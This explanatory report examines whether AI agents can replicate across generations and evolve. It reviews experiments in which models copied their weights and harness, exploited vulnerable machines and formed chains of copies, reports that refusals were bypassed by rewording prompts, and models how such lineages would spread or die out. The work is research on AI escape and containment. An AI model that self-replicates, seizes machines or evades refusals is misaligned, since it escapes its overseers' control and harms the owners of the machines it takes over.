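# Multi-generation AI replication: whether copies reproduce, inherit useful changes and undergo selection

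## What a replicating AI agent consists of and what evolution requires

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a computer by running commands, reading and writing files, and calling other programs. It replicates itself when it starts the steps that produce another running agent like it. In multi-generation replication, the copy makes its own copy, which makes another, forming a line of descent from the first agent.

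Biologists ask whether offspring resemble their parents and whether some variants leave more descendants than others. The same questions apply to AI agents that copy themselves. If inherited differences affect how many descendants an agent leaves, the population can change in ways that nobody designed. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) treats whether this can happen as a practical question because a system capable of Darwinian evolution can adapt.

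Most of the theory is older than language models. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions under which any population evolves by natural selection. Both ideas need some adapting to apply to an AI agent, and the first step is to identify the agent's parts.

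### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text and cannot copy anything. *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), therefore tests the model together with its tools. For the purpose of copying, an agent has seven parts.

| Part | What it is | How a copy comes by it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds | File copy, if the agent can reach the file; otherwise a new training run, or access to a server that holds them |
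| Harness | The software around the model that lets it run commands, use tools and keep notes | File copy, though supporting software may need a fresh installation |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives in every session | File copy |
| Memory | Notes and records that the agent keeps between sessions | File copy, for whatever the agent has saved |
| Tools | Programs and outside services that the harness can call | File copy or reinstallation for local programs; new access for outside services |
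| Credentials | Passwords and keys that open accounts | File copy for the key itself; an independent account must be obtained anew |
| Computing power | Processors, working memory and electricity | Obtained anew for every running copy |

The weights are usually the largest part of the agent. A model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about 54 gigabytes. A computer can copy those weights exactly with little computation, but rebuilding them by training takes far more. Hintze estimates that pre-training Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in general use, took on the order of 10²³ arithmetic operations.

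A model normally cannot read its own weights, because they produce its output but are not part of the text it receives. An agent with access to the right folder can still copy the weights file without reading it. Many agents lack that access because their harness runs on a customer's machine and sends text to a company's servers, where the weights stay. If such an agent copies all its files, the copy gets the harness, prompt and memory but not the weights, so it works only while the company's servers keep responding. Credentials can also tie copies together, since two copies with the same key share one account and one spending limit, and cancelling the key stops both.

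Computing power can't be copied like a file. Each additional agent uses part of an existing machine or needs another one, and somebody pays for it. Raizada and colleagues consider the ability to acquire computing power central to the more durable forms of replication, but leave it out of their benchmark because financial access and outside purchases are complex to simulate.

None of this disqualifies an agent as a replicator, meaning anything that brings about copies of itself. No known organism builds itself from nothing. Hintze notes that viruses use their host's entire metabolism and that humans need essential amino acids from outside. But anyone who claims replication should state which parts the agent copied and which the surroundings supplied, since moving 54 gigabytes of weights is different from moving a small program that keeps using a rented model.

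### Copying and reproducing

Several ordinary events resemble reproduction but don't count as it. Restarting a process runs the same files again in the same place, so there is still only one agent. A backup copies the files, but the copy doesn't run until someone starts it. When a user opens a second session with a chatbot, a second conversation does start running, but the company's software started it, both sessions use the company's weights, and neither session produced the other.

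Reproduction requires a new agent that keeps running if its parent stops and that can repeat the process. A copy is viable if it starts and runs, and fertile if it also produces a viable copy without human help. If the founder is generation 0 and its copies are generation 1, nobody can know that a generation 1 copy is fertile until a viable generation 2 copy exists. An experiment that stops at the first successful copy has therefore not tested reproduction in this sense.

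Raizada and colleagues grade replication on a scale: a file copy in the agent's own folder, a new process on the same machine, a copy in a neighbouring container (a sealed compartment that behaves much like a separate computer), a copy on a remote machine, and so on up to spread across a network. A separate scale grades how long the copy lasts. The replication scale is useful because it separates achievements that the word "self-replication" lumps together. But even the highest replication task in their suite requires the agent only to put its code into a neighbouring container and report the location. The copy doesn't have to run. By default the containers have about one gigabyte of disk, too little for the weights of any large model. The suite also stops after one generation of copies, so whether those copies can replicate remains open.

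### Von Neumann's scheme

According to an old argument, machines should not be able to reproduce. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of its product and the equipment to carry out that description, so it should be more complicated than what it builds. A machine that builds a copy of itself also seems to need an endless description, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on.

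In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann avoids both problems by using three units and a description. Here φ(X) denotes a complete description of a machine X.

- **A**, the constructor, takes φ(X) and builds X from loose parts in its surroundings.
- **B**, the copier, duplicates any description without acting on it.
- **C**, the control, switches A and B on in turn.

Von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, gives the order of events. C has A build the machine that the description specifies. C then has B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine, and sets the machine loose. Now let the description be that of the three units themselves:

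(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → a second (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The units can reproduce only in combination. A interprets the description φ to build the offspring, and B copies the same description into the offspring. φ describes only the machinery and need not describe itself, because B copies φ whatever it contains. This avoids an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions.

The scheme also shows which changes offspring inherit. Von Neumann adds a fourth unit, D, which plays no part in reproduction, and supposes a random change in one element. If the change affects A, B or C in the working machine, the machine usually fails to reproduce fully. If it affects the description of A, B or C, the machine produces a sterile offspring. If it affects the description of D, the offspring has a modified D, reproduces normally and passes the modification on. Von Neumann considered this capacity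 for heritable change part of the meaning of self-reproduction, which excludes growing crystals that would otherwise qualify.

An AI agent can follow the scheme by two quite different routes.

| Element of the scheme | Agent that copies its files | Model that writes the code to train its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Weights, harness, prompt and memory, as files | A string of program code that the model has learned to write out |
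| Interpreted | The new machine loads the files and runs them | A computer runs the string, which defines and trains a new model |
| Copied | A copy command duplicates the files | The string is also the training text, so the new model learns to write it out |
| Supplied from outside | Computer, operating system, electricity | The same, plus a program that runs the string and prompts the new model |
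| Heritable change | An edit to a copied file | An error in the string that the model writes out |

The building step is easy for the file-copying agent because any suitable computer already turns files into running programs. Von Neumann's distinction between machine and description still matters, because whatever the agent has worked out in its current session is part of the running machine and is lost when that machine stops, unless the agent saves it to a file that the copy receives. Damage to the lines of the harness that issue the copy command would produce a copy that runs but cannot copy itself. A reworded instruction about how to format reports would behave like a change in D.

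Hintze devised the longer route for a model that cannot read its own weights. Training uses the string to give the offspring new weights rather than the parent's, somewhat as an embryo develops from a genome. The offspring therefore lacks the parent's other knowledge unless the string includes it or arranges for the parent to teach it.

### What natural selection needs

Reproduction alone does not make a population evolve. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

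1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour ("phenotypic variation").
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments ("differential fitness").
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations ("fitness is heritable").

Lewontin's principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance. Traits can pass through genes or culture, so an agent's memory file can carry them just as its weights can. The principles do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in excess nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster, and agents with plenty of computing power could too.

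The third principle is worded incorrectly because it requires fitness to be heritable, when it is the trait that must be inherited. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, but in the next generation height no longer affects reproduction. Average height still rises, although fitness was not heritable. Lewontin himself referred to the trait in later versions of the principle. The corrected Darwinian conditions are variation, inheritance of that variation, and differences in reproduction that depend on it.

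Each of them can be missing from a population of agents that copies itself without difficulty.

If an agent and all its descendants copy every file exactly, the population has no variation. Some agents may leave more copies than others because they happen to run on faster machines, but the make-up of the population cannot change because all the copies are identical. Hintze therefore concludes that a model that replicates by copying its weight file does not evolve. This is true of the weights, but an agent may also copy its prompt and memory, which change in ordinary use.

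Variation is not always inherited. Suppose one agent discovers a quicker way to copy itself and leaves five copies while other agents leave two. If it never writes the method down, its offspring start from the old files and leave two copies each, so the advantage lasts only one generation.

Some inherited variation makes no difference to reproduction. Suppose an agent changes the name it signs its messages with and saves the new name to memory. All its descendants use the new name, and they copy themselves as often as other agents do. The name may become common or die out, but only by chance, a process biologists call drift.

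Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection requires neither faithful copying nor random variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) recounts the biologist Richard Dawkins's argument that natural selection requires replicators, his word for things that self-replicate. Godfrey-Smith takes that idea to involve faithful copying and rejects it, since offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parental generation. Because he doesn't require variation to be random, an agent that rewrites its copy's prompt on purpose still supplies variation, although selection may then explain less of the outcome. Hintze uses a narrower definition and would call a lineage that copies its weights and then retrains the copy "Lamarckian self-modification". Part of this disagreement is about terminology. The wider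 definition is more practical for experiments, since researchers can measure whether altered copies leave more descendants without first determining whether the alteration was deliberate.

If a company shuts down its unreliable agents and nothing reproduces, the mix of agents changes, but there is no new generation. Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as part of natural selection, but insufficient by itself. The speed of reproduction can matter even when agents have the same number of offspring. Suppose every agent makes two copies and then stops running, but type A takes one day and type B takes two. By Godfrey-Smith's calculation for the equivalent biological case, A multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2, about 1.41. After four days, one type A founder has 16 running descendants and one type B founder has 4.

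A population may not change even when it meets all the conditions for evolution. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which a trait improves reproduction and has a heritability of 0.74, meaning that about three quarters of a difference between parents reappears between their offspring. The population stays the same because offspring also tend to have less of the trait than their parents, which offsets the reproductive advantage. Similarly, agents with detailed notes might leave more copies, but the population's notes might not become more detailed if each copy loses some of them. Researchers therefore have to observe the change itself as well as check the conditions.

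A full test has to take its questions in order, because a failure at one leaves little to measure at the next:

1. Does the copy start and run, and does it produce a running copy of its own without human help?
2. How many fertile copies does each agent leave before it stops, and how quickly?
3. Which agent descended from which?
4. When parents differ in their prompts, memory, tools, code or weights, do their offspring differ in the same way?
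5. Where do new differences come from: copying errors, the agent's own edits, or people?
6. Do agents with certain inherited differences leave more fertile descendants, by a wider margin than chance would produce and without a person choosing the winners?
7. Would the same hold outside the laboratory, where an agent must find its own computing power and people may try to shut it down?

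## Copies that can make copies

A researcher can find out within minutes whether a copy is viable by sending it a message. Testing whether it can make copies takes longer because it has to go through the whole replication process itself. A copy that responds normally may still fail to reproduce for several reasons. Its parent may have installed the model without the harness, so the copy answers questions but can't run commands. It may have the harness but no instruction to copy itself, or its startup script may point to a folder that exists only on the parent's machine. All these copies count as successes in the first generation, and the fault appears only when they fail to produce a second generation.

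Copying a model's files does not always produce a viable copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, reports how far agents got when told to install a language model on a second computer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the task in 37 runs. It transferred the model's weights in 32 of them (86%) and started the software that serves the model in 26, but the new copy answered in only 6 (16%).

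### Cases that are hard to classify

Agents often start sub-agents, extra sessions that each handle one part of a job. When Air and colleagues tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the main agent started a sub-agent to do the copying because one session could run out of room for text. A sub-agent can do much of what its parent does, but it depends on the parent's machine and model server and stops when they stop. It is therefore part of the parent, however many sub-agents run at once. If a sub-agent sets up the weights and harness on another machine and starts them there, the new agent is the offspring.

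Repairs by people are another difficulty. Suppose a copy won't start because a piece of supporting software is missing, and a researcher installs it. The copy now runs, but the parent gets no credit for a viable copy because it needed help to produce one. If the repaired copy then reproduces unaided, its files are evidently good enough for reproduction, and the simplest way to keep accurate records is to treat it as the founder of a new lineage. A copy that somebody has to start by hand should be treated the same way.

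When an agent runs on a closed model, which its maker offers only through its own servers, its offspring may not be a copy at all. An agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 cannot reach its own weights, so Air and colleagues gave it the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It produced a Qwen agent that responded in 81% of the runs that it did not refuse. Qwen succeeded in 19% of runs when it did the installing. The 81% therefore measures Opus 4.6's skill at installing another model. The researchers intended that figure as an estimate of what open-weight models might achieve once they catch up.

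*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) left closed models out of its tests because a copy of one would still depend on the company's server.

Some agents in the Palisade tests downloaded the same model to the new machine from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of sending their own weights. The resulting copy is just as viable and can be fertile. But the parent supplied less of it, and a lineage that always reproduces this way depends on the site keeping the file available.

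### How often a first copy runs

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran their experiment in December 2024 with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They started each agent in a folder that contained its own weights and harness, and instructed it to create a running copy of itself on the same machine, which could run two complete agents at once. A trial succeeded if the agent, without human help, created a second agent that had the same functions, stayed running and was separate from the first. The researchers gave each model ten trials and restored the machine to its original state after each one. Llama succeeded in five trials and Qwen in nine.

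Ten trials give only a rough estimate of each model's success rate. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the Wilson method, run from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen. The trials also ended once a copy was running. A copy with "the same functions" should be able to replicate, but these trials did not test this.

A test should make the copy do some work, because a check that looked only for a running program could have counted some of the failures as successes. In three trials Llama had no workable method. In one example, the agent's plan left out the model process that a copy needs, and in some cases the agent started a dummy server in the model's place. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model server because it suspected a conflict with the new one, which ended its run.

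The same group tested 32 systems in a wider study in March 2025. Eleven could replicate themselves, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Air and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of its trials in that work, but stress that the agent had direct access to the target.

*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an essay about the 2024 paper, accepts that the agents copied their weights and harness and adapted to errors. But it argues that they fell short of the threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation" proposed by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The term covers a model that deploys and spreads itself without human control, but the Fudan researchers provided the machine and everything on it.

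Air and colleagues set a harder task that required the agent first to gain control of a second, deliberately vulnerable computer. In most runs, the two computers were containers on one server. The agent then had to transfer the weights (about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B), install the software that runs them, and set up the harness. A run succeeded if the copy responded, even if it could not continue the chain. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre processor, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 4 of 31 runs, and its predecessor of the same size succeeded in none of 25.

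Qwen3.6-27B got the weights onto the new machine in 27 of its 48 runs, but 11 of those 27 never led to a responding copy. Air and colleagues say that late failures usually came from transfers that timed out or sessions that ran out of room for text, rather than from limits on the model's abilities. Better software might prevent such failures, but for now they reduce the number of offspring as much as a lack of skill would.

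The percentages also exclude runs in which the agent refused the task. That makes sense for measuring skill, but an estimate of reproduction should include refusals, because an agent that refuses makes no copies. With refusals included, Qwen3.6-27B succeeds in 16 of 59 runs (27%) and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 9 of 124 (7%).

### Benchmarks that do not follow the copies

Three other well-known tests don't go as far as measuring whether a copy can make further copies. One is RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting a model up on new machines, and staying there for long periods. AISI scores the component tasks separately. It reasons that a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate autonomously, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all would succeed in replicating.

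Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. A copy that gets only one attempt would be less likely to succeed.

SOCK, too, stops at the first copy. It includes a scale for how long a copy lasts, which Raizada and colleagues say earlier experiments often ignored. They also say those experiments gave too little weight to practical limits such as the cost of computing power. How long a copy lasts matters for fertility because it must survive long enough to finish copying itself. In the Palisade tests, one round of replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that crashed after ten minutes would be viable but sterile.

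*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study from Shanghai by Zhang and colleagues, examines whether agents try to replicate. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried under operational pressure when they had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose shared software can start extra copies of a program on request. These attempts did not necessarily produce viable copies. Air and colleagues also list the study among earlier work in which no copy repeated the process against a new target.

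### Second and later generations

Pan and colleagues tested a second generation on a single machine. They told an agent to replicate itself and then to tell the new agent to do the same. Both models produced successful cases, in which the first agent sent the instruction to its copy and the copy made another. This is evidence that copies could make copies as early as December 2024. However, the description of the experiment gives no number of attempts or success rate, so the 50% and 90% success rates apply only to the first generation. The instruction also covered only two rounds and didn't tell generation 1 to pass the task on, so a generation 2 copy could have been fully functional and still have done nothing.

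Air and colleagues tested later rounds in three ways. In the largest set of runs, they saved the state of the target container after a successful replication, loaded it as the new host, and had their software start an agent there against another target. Because their software started the agent each time, these copies do not strictly count as fertile. The runs test whether the files one agent left behind can support another round.

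With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second (10 of 114 runs) and 6% in the third (6 of 94). The agents gained full control of the target in 94% and 96% of runs in the later rounds, compared with 64% in the first, so harder targets are not the obvious explanation. Among the runs that gained control, the share that produced a responding copy fell from 30% in the first round to 9% in the second and 7% in the third. Air and colleagues conclude that the copies "mostly retained" their abilities, which fits the early part of the task much better than the copying. Inherited faults could explain the decline, but the target machines also changed from round to round, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

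A second set of runs removed the outside help, so the chain could continue only if a sub-agent started the next agent on the new copy. This happened in two of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and one of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These figures include every launch, whether or not the next agent went on to succeed.

The best evidence for fertile copies is a chain across four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The agent installed its weights and harness on the American machine, passed on the original prompt and started the new agent. That agent did the same in Finland, and the Finnish agent did the same in India. The three rounds took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Counting the Canadian agent as generation 0, generations 1 and 2 were fertile. The researchers believe that generation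 3, in India, could have continued the chain, but they stopped the experiment while it was still running and before it could make a copy.

The researchers report one such chain but not the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated. They also set the route in advance, so that the same target name on each machine led to the next one in line. The prompt could therefore stay the same word for word, and each copy had exactly one place to go, so the lineage could get longer but could not branch.

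In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested whether small models could replicate on cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The simplifications included removing some security steps, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

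The main test started with an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, reports that GLM-5.2 completed the sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. It installed Llama 3.1 8B on each device. GLM-5.2 itself has 744 billion parameters, too many for the devices to hold, so it ran on a separate server. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the agent also transferred its harness and launched the next generation once the installed model passed a check.

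The harness spread together with a small model, while the model that directed the copying stayed on its server. Switching that server off would have stopped the spread. It is also impossible to tell from the number of devices alone how many generations there were. The first agent could have made all seven copies itself, which would make them all generation 1, or each copy could have made the next, down to generation 7.

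The same Chinese account describes six "generations" of Qwen3.5-9B that handed down notes about earlier failures. The researchers' software started a new agent when the previous one got stuck. No agent produced its successor, so these are not generations of copies.

Another Anthropic test makes it harder to say what one copy is. The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box held a working model on its own, so the 15 boxes together made up one agent's model. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that rate, a copying job that needed 10,000 tokens would take about seven hours.

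If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and think small models that spread their own weights may be possible soon after. Tom's Hardware notes that, for now, no model that completes the sequence reliably is small enough to fit on the devices. Letting Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8 did not help because the small model could not work out what to ask, 华尔街见闻 reports.

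| Experiment | What the agent installed | Trials, without refusals | Result | Latest generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Own weights and harness | 10 | 5 running copies (50%) | 1 |
| Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B | Own weights and harness | 10 | 9 running copies (90%) | 1 |
| Pan and colleagues, chain | Own weights and harness | No number given | Successful cases with both models | 2 |
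| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Own weights and harness | 48 | 16 running copies (33%) | 1 |
| Air and colleagues, Opus 4.6 | Qwen weights and harness | 36 | 29 running copies (81%) | None of its own kind |
| Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Qwen weights and harness | 36 | 12 running copies (33%) | None of its own kind |
| Air and colleagues, four machines | Own weights, harness and prompt | One chain reported | Three steps in 2 h 41 min | 3 |
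| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | Harness and Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | All eight devices in 4 trials, seven in 1 | Between 1 and 7 for the harness |

### Estimating a chain from a single step

With so few complete chains, it is tempting to estimate their success rate from the first generation. Qwen3.6-27B produced a running copy in 33% of the runs that it did not refuse. If every copy gets one attempt and does as well as the founder, the chance of three successful steps in a row is

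0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 ≈ 0.036

or 3.6%, about one chain in 28. The uncertainty grows with every step. With 48 runs, the 95% interval for one step is about 22% to 47%, which allows anything from 1% to 11% for three. Extra attempts change the answer even more. If a copy keeps running after a failure and can try three times in all, with independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three steps in a row then succeed 34% of the time.

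The calculation assumes that later copies are as good as the founder, but they can lose files or end up with files in the wrong places. The copies in the Palisade tests differed in their folders, startup scripts and configuration files, and the next agent had to work out the setup its parent had left. Later copies can also lose the instruction, as generation 2 did by design in the Fudan chain.

Copies can also lose ability, most clearly when a strong model installs a weaker one. Opus 4.6 has an 81% chance of completing the first step in a chain, but the model it installs, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has only about a 19% chance at each of the next two. The chance of completing all three steps is about 3%, compared with 53% if every step had the first step's success rate.

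The runs from saved containers are a measured example of the same error. If every round had the first-round success rate of 19%, the chance of three successes in a row would be about 0.7%. The rates Air and colleagues measured in the three rounds multiply to about 0.1%, one seventh of that.

Multiplying the one-step success rate can also give too low a figure. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of the prompt, and some may work better than others. Suppose half the founders have a prompt that succeeds 60% of the time and the other half have one that succeeds 6% of the time. The average for one step is still 33%. But if each copy inherits its founder's prompt, three steps succeed 21.6% of the time with the good prompt and almost never with the bad one. The average is then about 11%, compared with 3.6% from multiplication. Nobody has published the number of attempts behind the four-machine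 chain, so the chain can't show whether 3.6% is too high or too low for Qwen3.6-27B.

### Weak targets and explicit instructions

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the machines easy to take over. Each had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, and the prompt named the target. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and people have written them for decades.

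The researchers reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after an agent has taken over a machine, and that models are getting better at taking over machines. They also put more weight on the trend than on present limits. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

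The first part of the reply is sound for fertility, since a model's ability to rebuild itself on a machine does not depend on how well the machine was guarded. The trend is weaker evidence, because all of those models were installing Qwen and none could copy itself. The nearest comparison among models that copied their own weights is between the two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters. From one to the other, the success rate rose from 0 of 25 runs to 4 of 31, a much smaller increase.

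The experiment's supply of machines differs more from real conditions than its weak defences do. Every target had suitable processors and enough disk space. Outside the laboratory, a copy that cannot get such a machine cannot reproduce, however capable it is. Air and colleagues think that finding powerful servers that an agent can reach and take over is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they did not test this.

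Another objection is that the agents replicated because people told them to. The researchers agree that they measured ability, not inclination, and write that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. They cite AISI, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The objection is somewhat weaker for later generations. In the four-machine chain, a person gave the instruction once and every later copy received it from its parent, so someone who wanted such a lineage would need to write only the first prompt.

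The copies would still have to comply with the prompt. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of first-round runs, none of the second-round runs and 78% of third-round runs. Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent and could get around them by describing the task differently. If a copy refuses a prompt passed down word for word, its parent would have to rewrite the prompt to get around the refusal in this way. In a lineage that cannot branch, one lasting refusal stops replication.

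## How many copies each copy makes

A lineage can branch when its copies have several places to go, unlike the four-machine chain. Its growth then depends on how many copies each agent makes. The reproduction number, R, is the mean number of fertile copies that one replicator produces before it stops running. If R is 2, each generation is on average twice as large as the one before, and if R is 0.5, half as large. Epidemiologists use the same number for infections.

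R determines whether a population grows. How fast it grows also depends on the generation time, which is the average time between an agent starting and its copies starting. If R is 2 and the generation time is one hour, a founder has about 1,000 descendants in generation 10 after ten hours. If the generation time is three days, the same growth takes a month. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* puts the average step in the four-machine chain at about 50 minutes, whereas Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap household devices to take days to double its numbers.

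### How lineages die out

Even with a high R, a founder can fail before it makes its first copy. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied the equivalent problem for family surnames in 1874. In their model, now called the Galton–Watson branching process, each member of a lineage leaves a random number of offspring, independently of the others and with the same probabilities.

If R is below 1, the lineage is certain to die out. The same is true when R is exactly 1, unless every agent always makes exactly one copy. If R is above 1, the lineage can grow without limit but may still die out by chance, usually in the first few generations.

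The probability of extinction, q, follows from a short argument. A lineage dies out if every lineage started by the founder's copies dies out. Suppose each agent gets three independent attempts to copy itself, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. An attempt either fails (probability 1 − p) or produces a copy whose own lineage later dies out (probability pq). Therefore

q = (1 − p + pq)³

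The value q = 1 always solves this equation. When R is above 1, the equation also has a smaller solution, which is the true probability of extinction. The three attempts are an assumption, since nobody has measured how many an agent would get.

Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the runs that it did not refuse. With three attempts per copy, that gives an R of 3 × 0.33 = 0.99. Some of its running copies would fail all three of their own attempts, but this does not lower R. Agents that make at least one running copy make 1.42 on average, and 70% of those copies reproduce in turn, which gives 1.42 × 0.70 = 0.99 copies that reproduce.

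| Success rate per attempt | R with three attempts | Mean number of descendants | Chance that the lineage dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 0.57 | 1.3 | Certain |
| 27% (Qwen3.6-27B, counting refusals as failures) | 0.81 | About 4 | Certain |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 0.99 | 99 | Certain |
| 47% (upper end of the 95% interval for Qwen3.6-27B) | 1.41 | No limit | 31% |
| 81% (Opus 4.6, if its copies were as good as itself) | 2.43 | No limit | 0.8% |

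A lineage that is certain to die out can still last many generations. At an R of 0.99, one lineage in five reaches generation 10. The estimate for Qwen3.6-27B is too uncertain to tell whether its R is above or below 1, since the 95% interval for its success rate allows an R from about 0.66 to 1.41.

At a success rate of 81%, the equation becomes q = (0.19 + 0.81q)³, which gives a chance of extinction of about 0.8%. Most of that is the chance that the founder fails all three attempts, 0.19³ or 0.7%. The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the problem that spoils one attempt, such as a missing file or a refusal, also spoils the other two, an agent makes three copies 81% of the time and none 19% of the time. R is still 2.43, but the chance of extinction rises to about 20%.

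All these values of R are probably somewhat too high, because Air and colleagues counted every responding copy as a success. If one in ten responding copies lacked something it needed to reproduce, 0.99 would fall to 0.89 and 2.43 to 2.19.

### When the copies are weaker than the founder

In the Palisade tests, the R of 2.43 applied only to the founder, Opus 4.6, and not to a whole lineage. Opus 4.6 achieved its 81% success rate by installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own first-round runs. If each model makes three attempts, Opus 4.6 leaves an average of 2.43 copies, but each copy leaves only 0.57. The lineage dies out after about six descendants. It would die out sooner at the 9% and 6% rates that Air and colleagues measured in later rounds.

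If Opus could install Qwen3.6-27B just as reliably, the copies would have an R of 0.99 and the average number of descendants would rise to 243. The lineage would still die out. A strong founder makes the lineage larger, but whether the lineage continues depends on the R of the copies.

A founder that never stops running is a special case because it can keep replacing copies that fail. Some copies will always be running until somebody switches the founder off, after which their number will dwindle. GLM-5.2 was such a founder in Zhou and Freeman's test, where it directed the copying from its own server. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. A small model left alone on those devices would therefore probably have an R close to zero.

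### Palisade's 13,000 copies

Palisade also built a public simulator of what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world as in its tests. The Decoder reports that the simulator uses the measured copying times and success rates, lets every copy make further copies, and assumes unlimited targets. Opus produced 13,000 simulated copies in 12 hours, which Palisade describes as an upper limit.

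Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure. Suppose every agent attempts to copy itself every 45 minutes, the midpoint of the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues measured, and succeeds 81% of the time. The population then multiplies by 1.81 each round. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300.

That calculation assumes every copy is as good at copying as Opus. If the copies instead succeed at Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's measured rate of 19%, while Opus stays at 81%, there would be only about 65 copies after 12 hours. The calculation also assumes agents never stop making copies. If every agent kept the 81% rate but stopped after three attempts, they would make about 3,500 copies in total.

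The population of 65 copies would still be growing, even though three attempts at a 19% success rate give an R (the average number of copies each copy makes) below 1. With unlimited time, each copy gets more than three attempts, and six are enough to raise R to 1.14. Qwen3.6-27B needs only four attempts to exceed 1. R therefore depends on the model's ability, how long an agent survives and how many targets it finds.

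Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt every 45 minutes, a copy could make 320 attempts in that time and produce about 60 new copies at a 19% success rate. It would need at least that many suitable machines within reach, which the simulation provides.

### Full networks, secured machines and clean-ups

Suppose agents pick suitable machines at random and waste an attempt whenever the machine already holds a copy. R is then proportional to the share of machines still free, so an R of 2.43 drops to 1 once 59% of the machines are occupied. If owners secure 59% of the machines beforehand, R never rises above 1, just as vaccination can stop an epidemic without reaching everybody.

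In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran a self-copying agent for a week on an isolated network of 33 machines and repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the agent spread to 20.4 machines and reached 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven generations. At the pace of Palisade's simulation, copies would outnumber the machines in less than five hours.

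These runs also show why researchers can't work out the initial R from the final count. A founder and its 20 descendants are 21 agents that made 20 copies, an average of just under one each. Every lineage that stops growing has an average below one, even if it began by doubling every hour. To estimate the initial R, researchers have to count copies early, while free machines are still plentiful.

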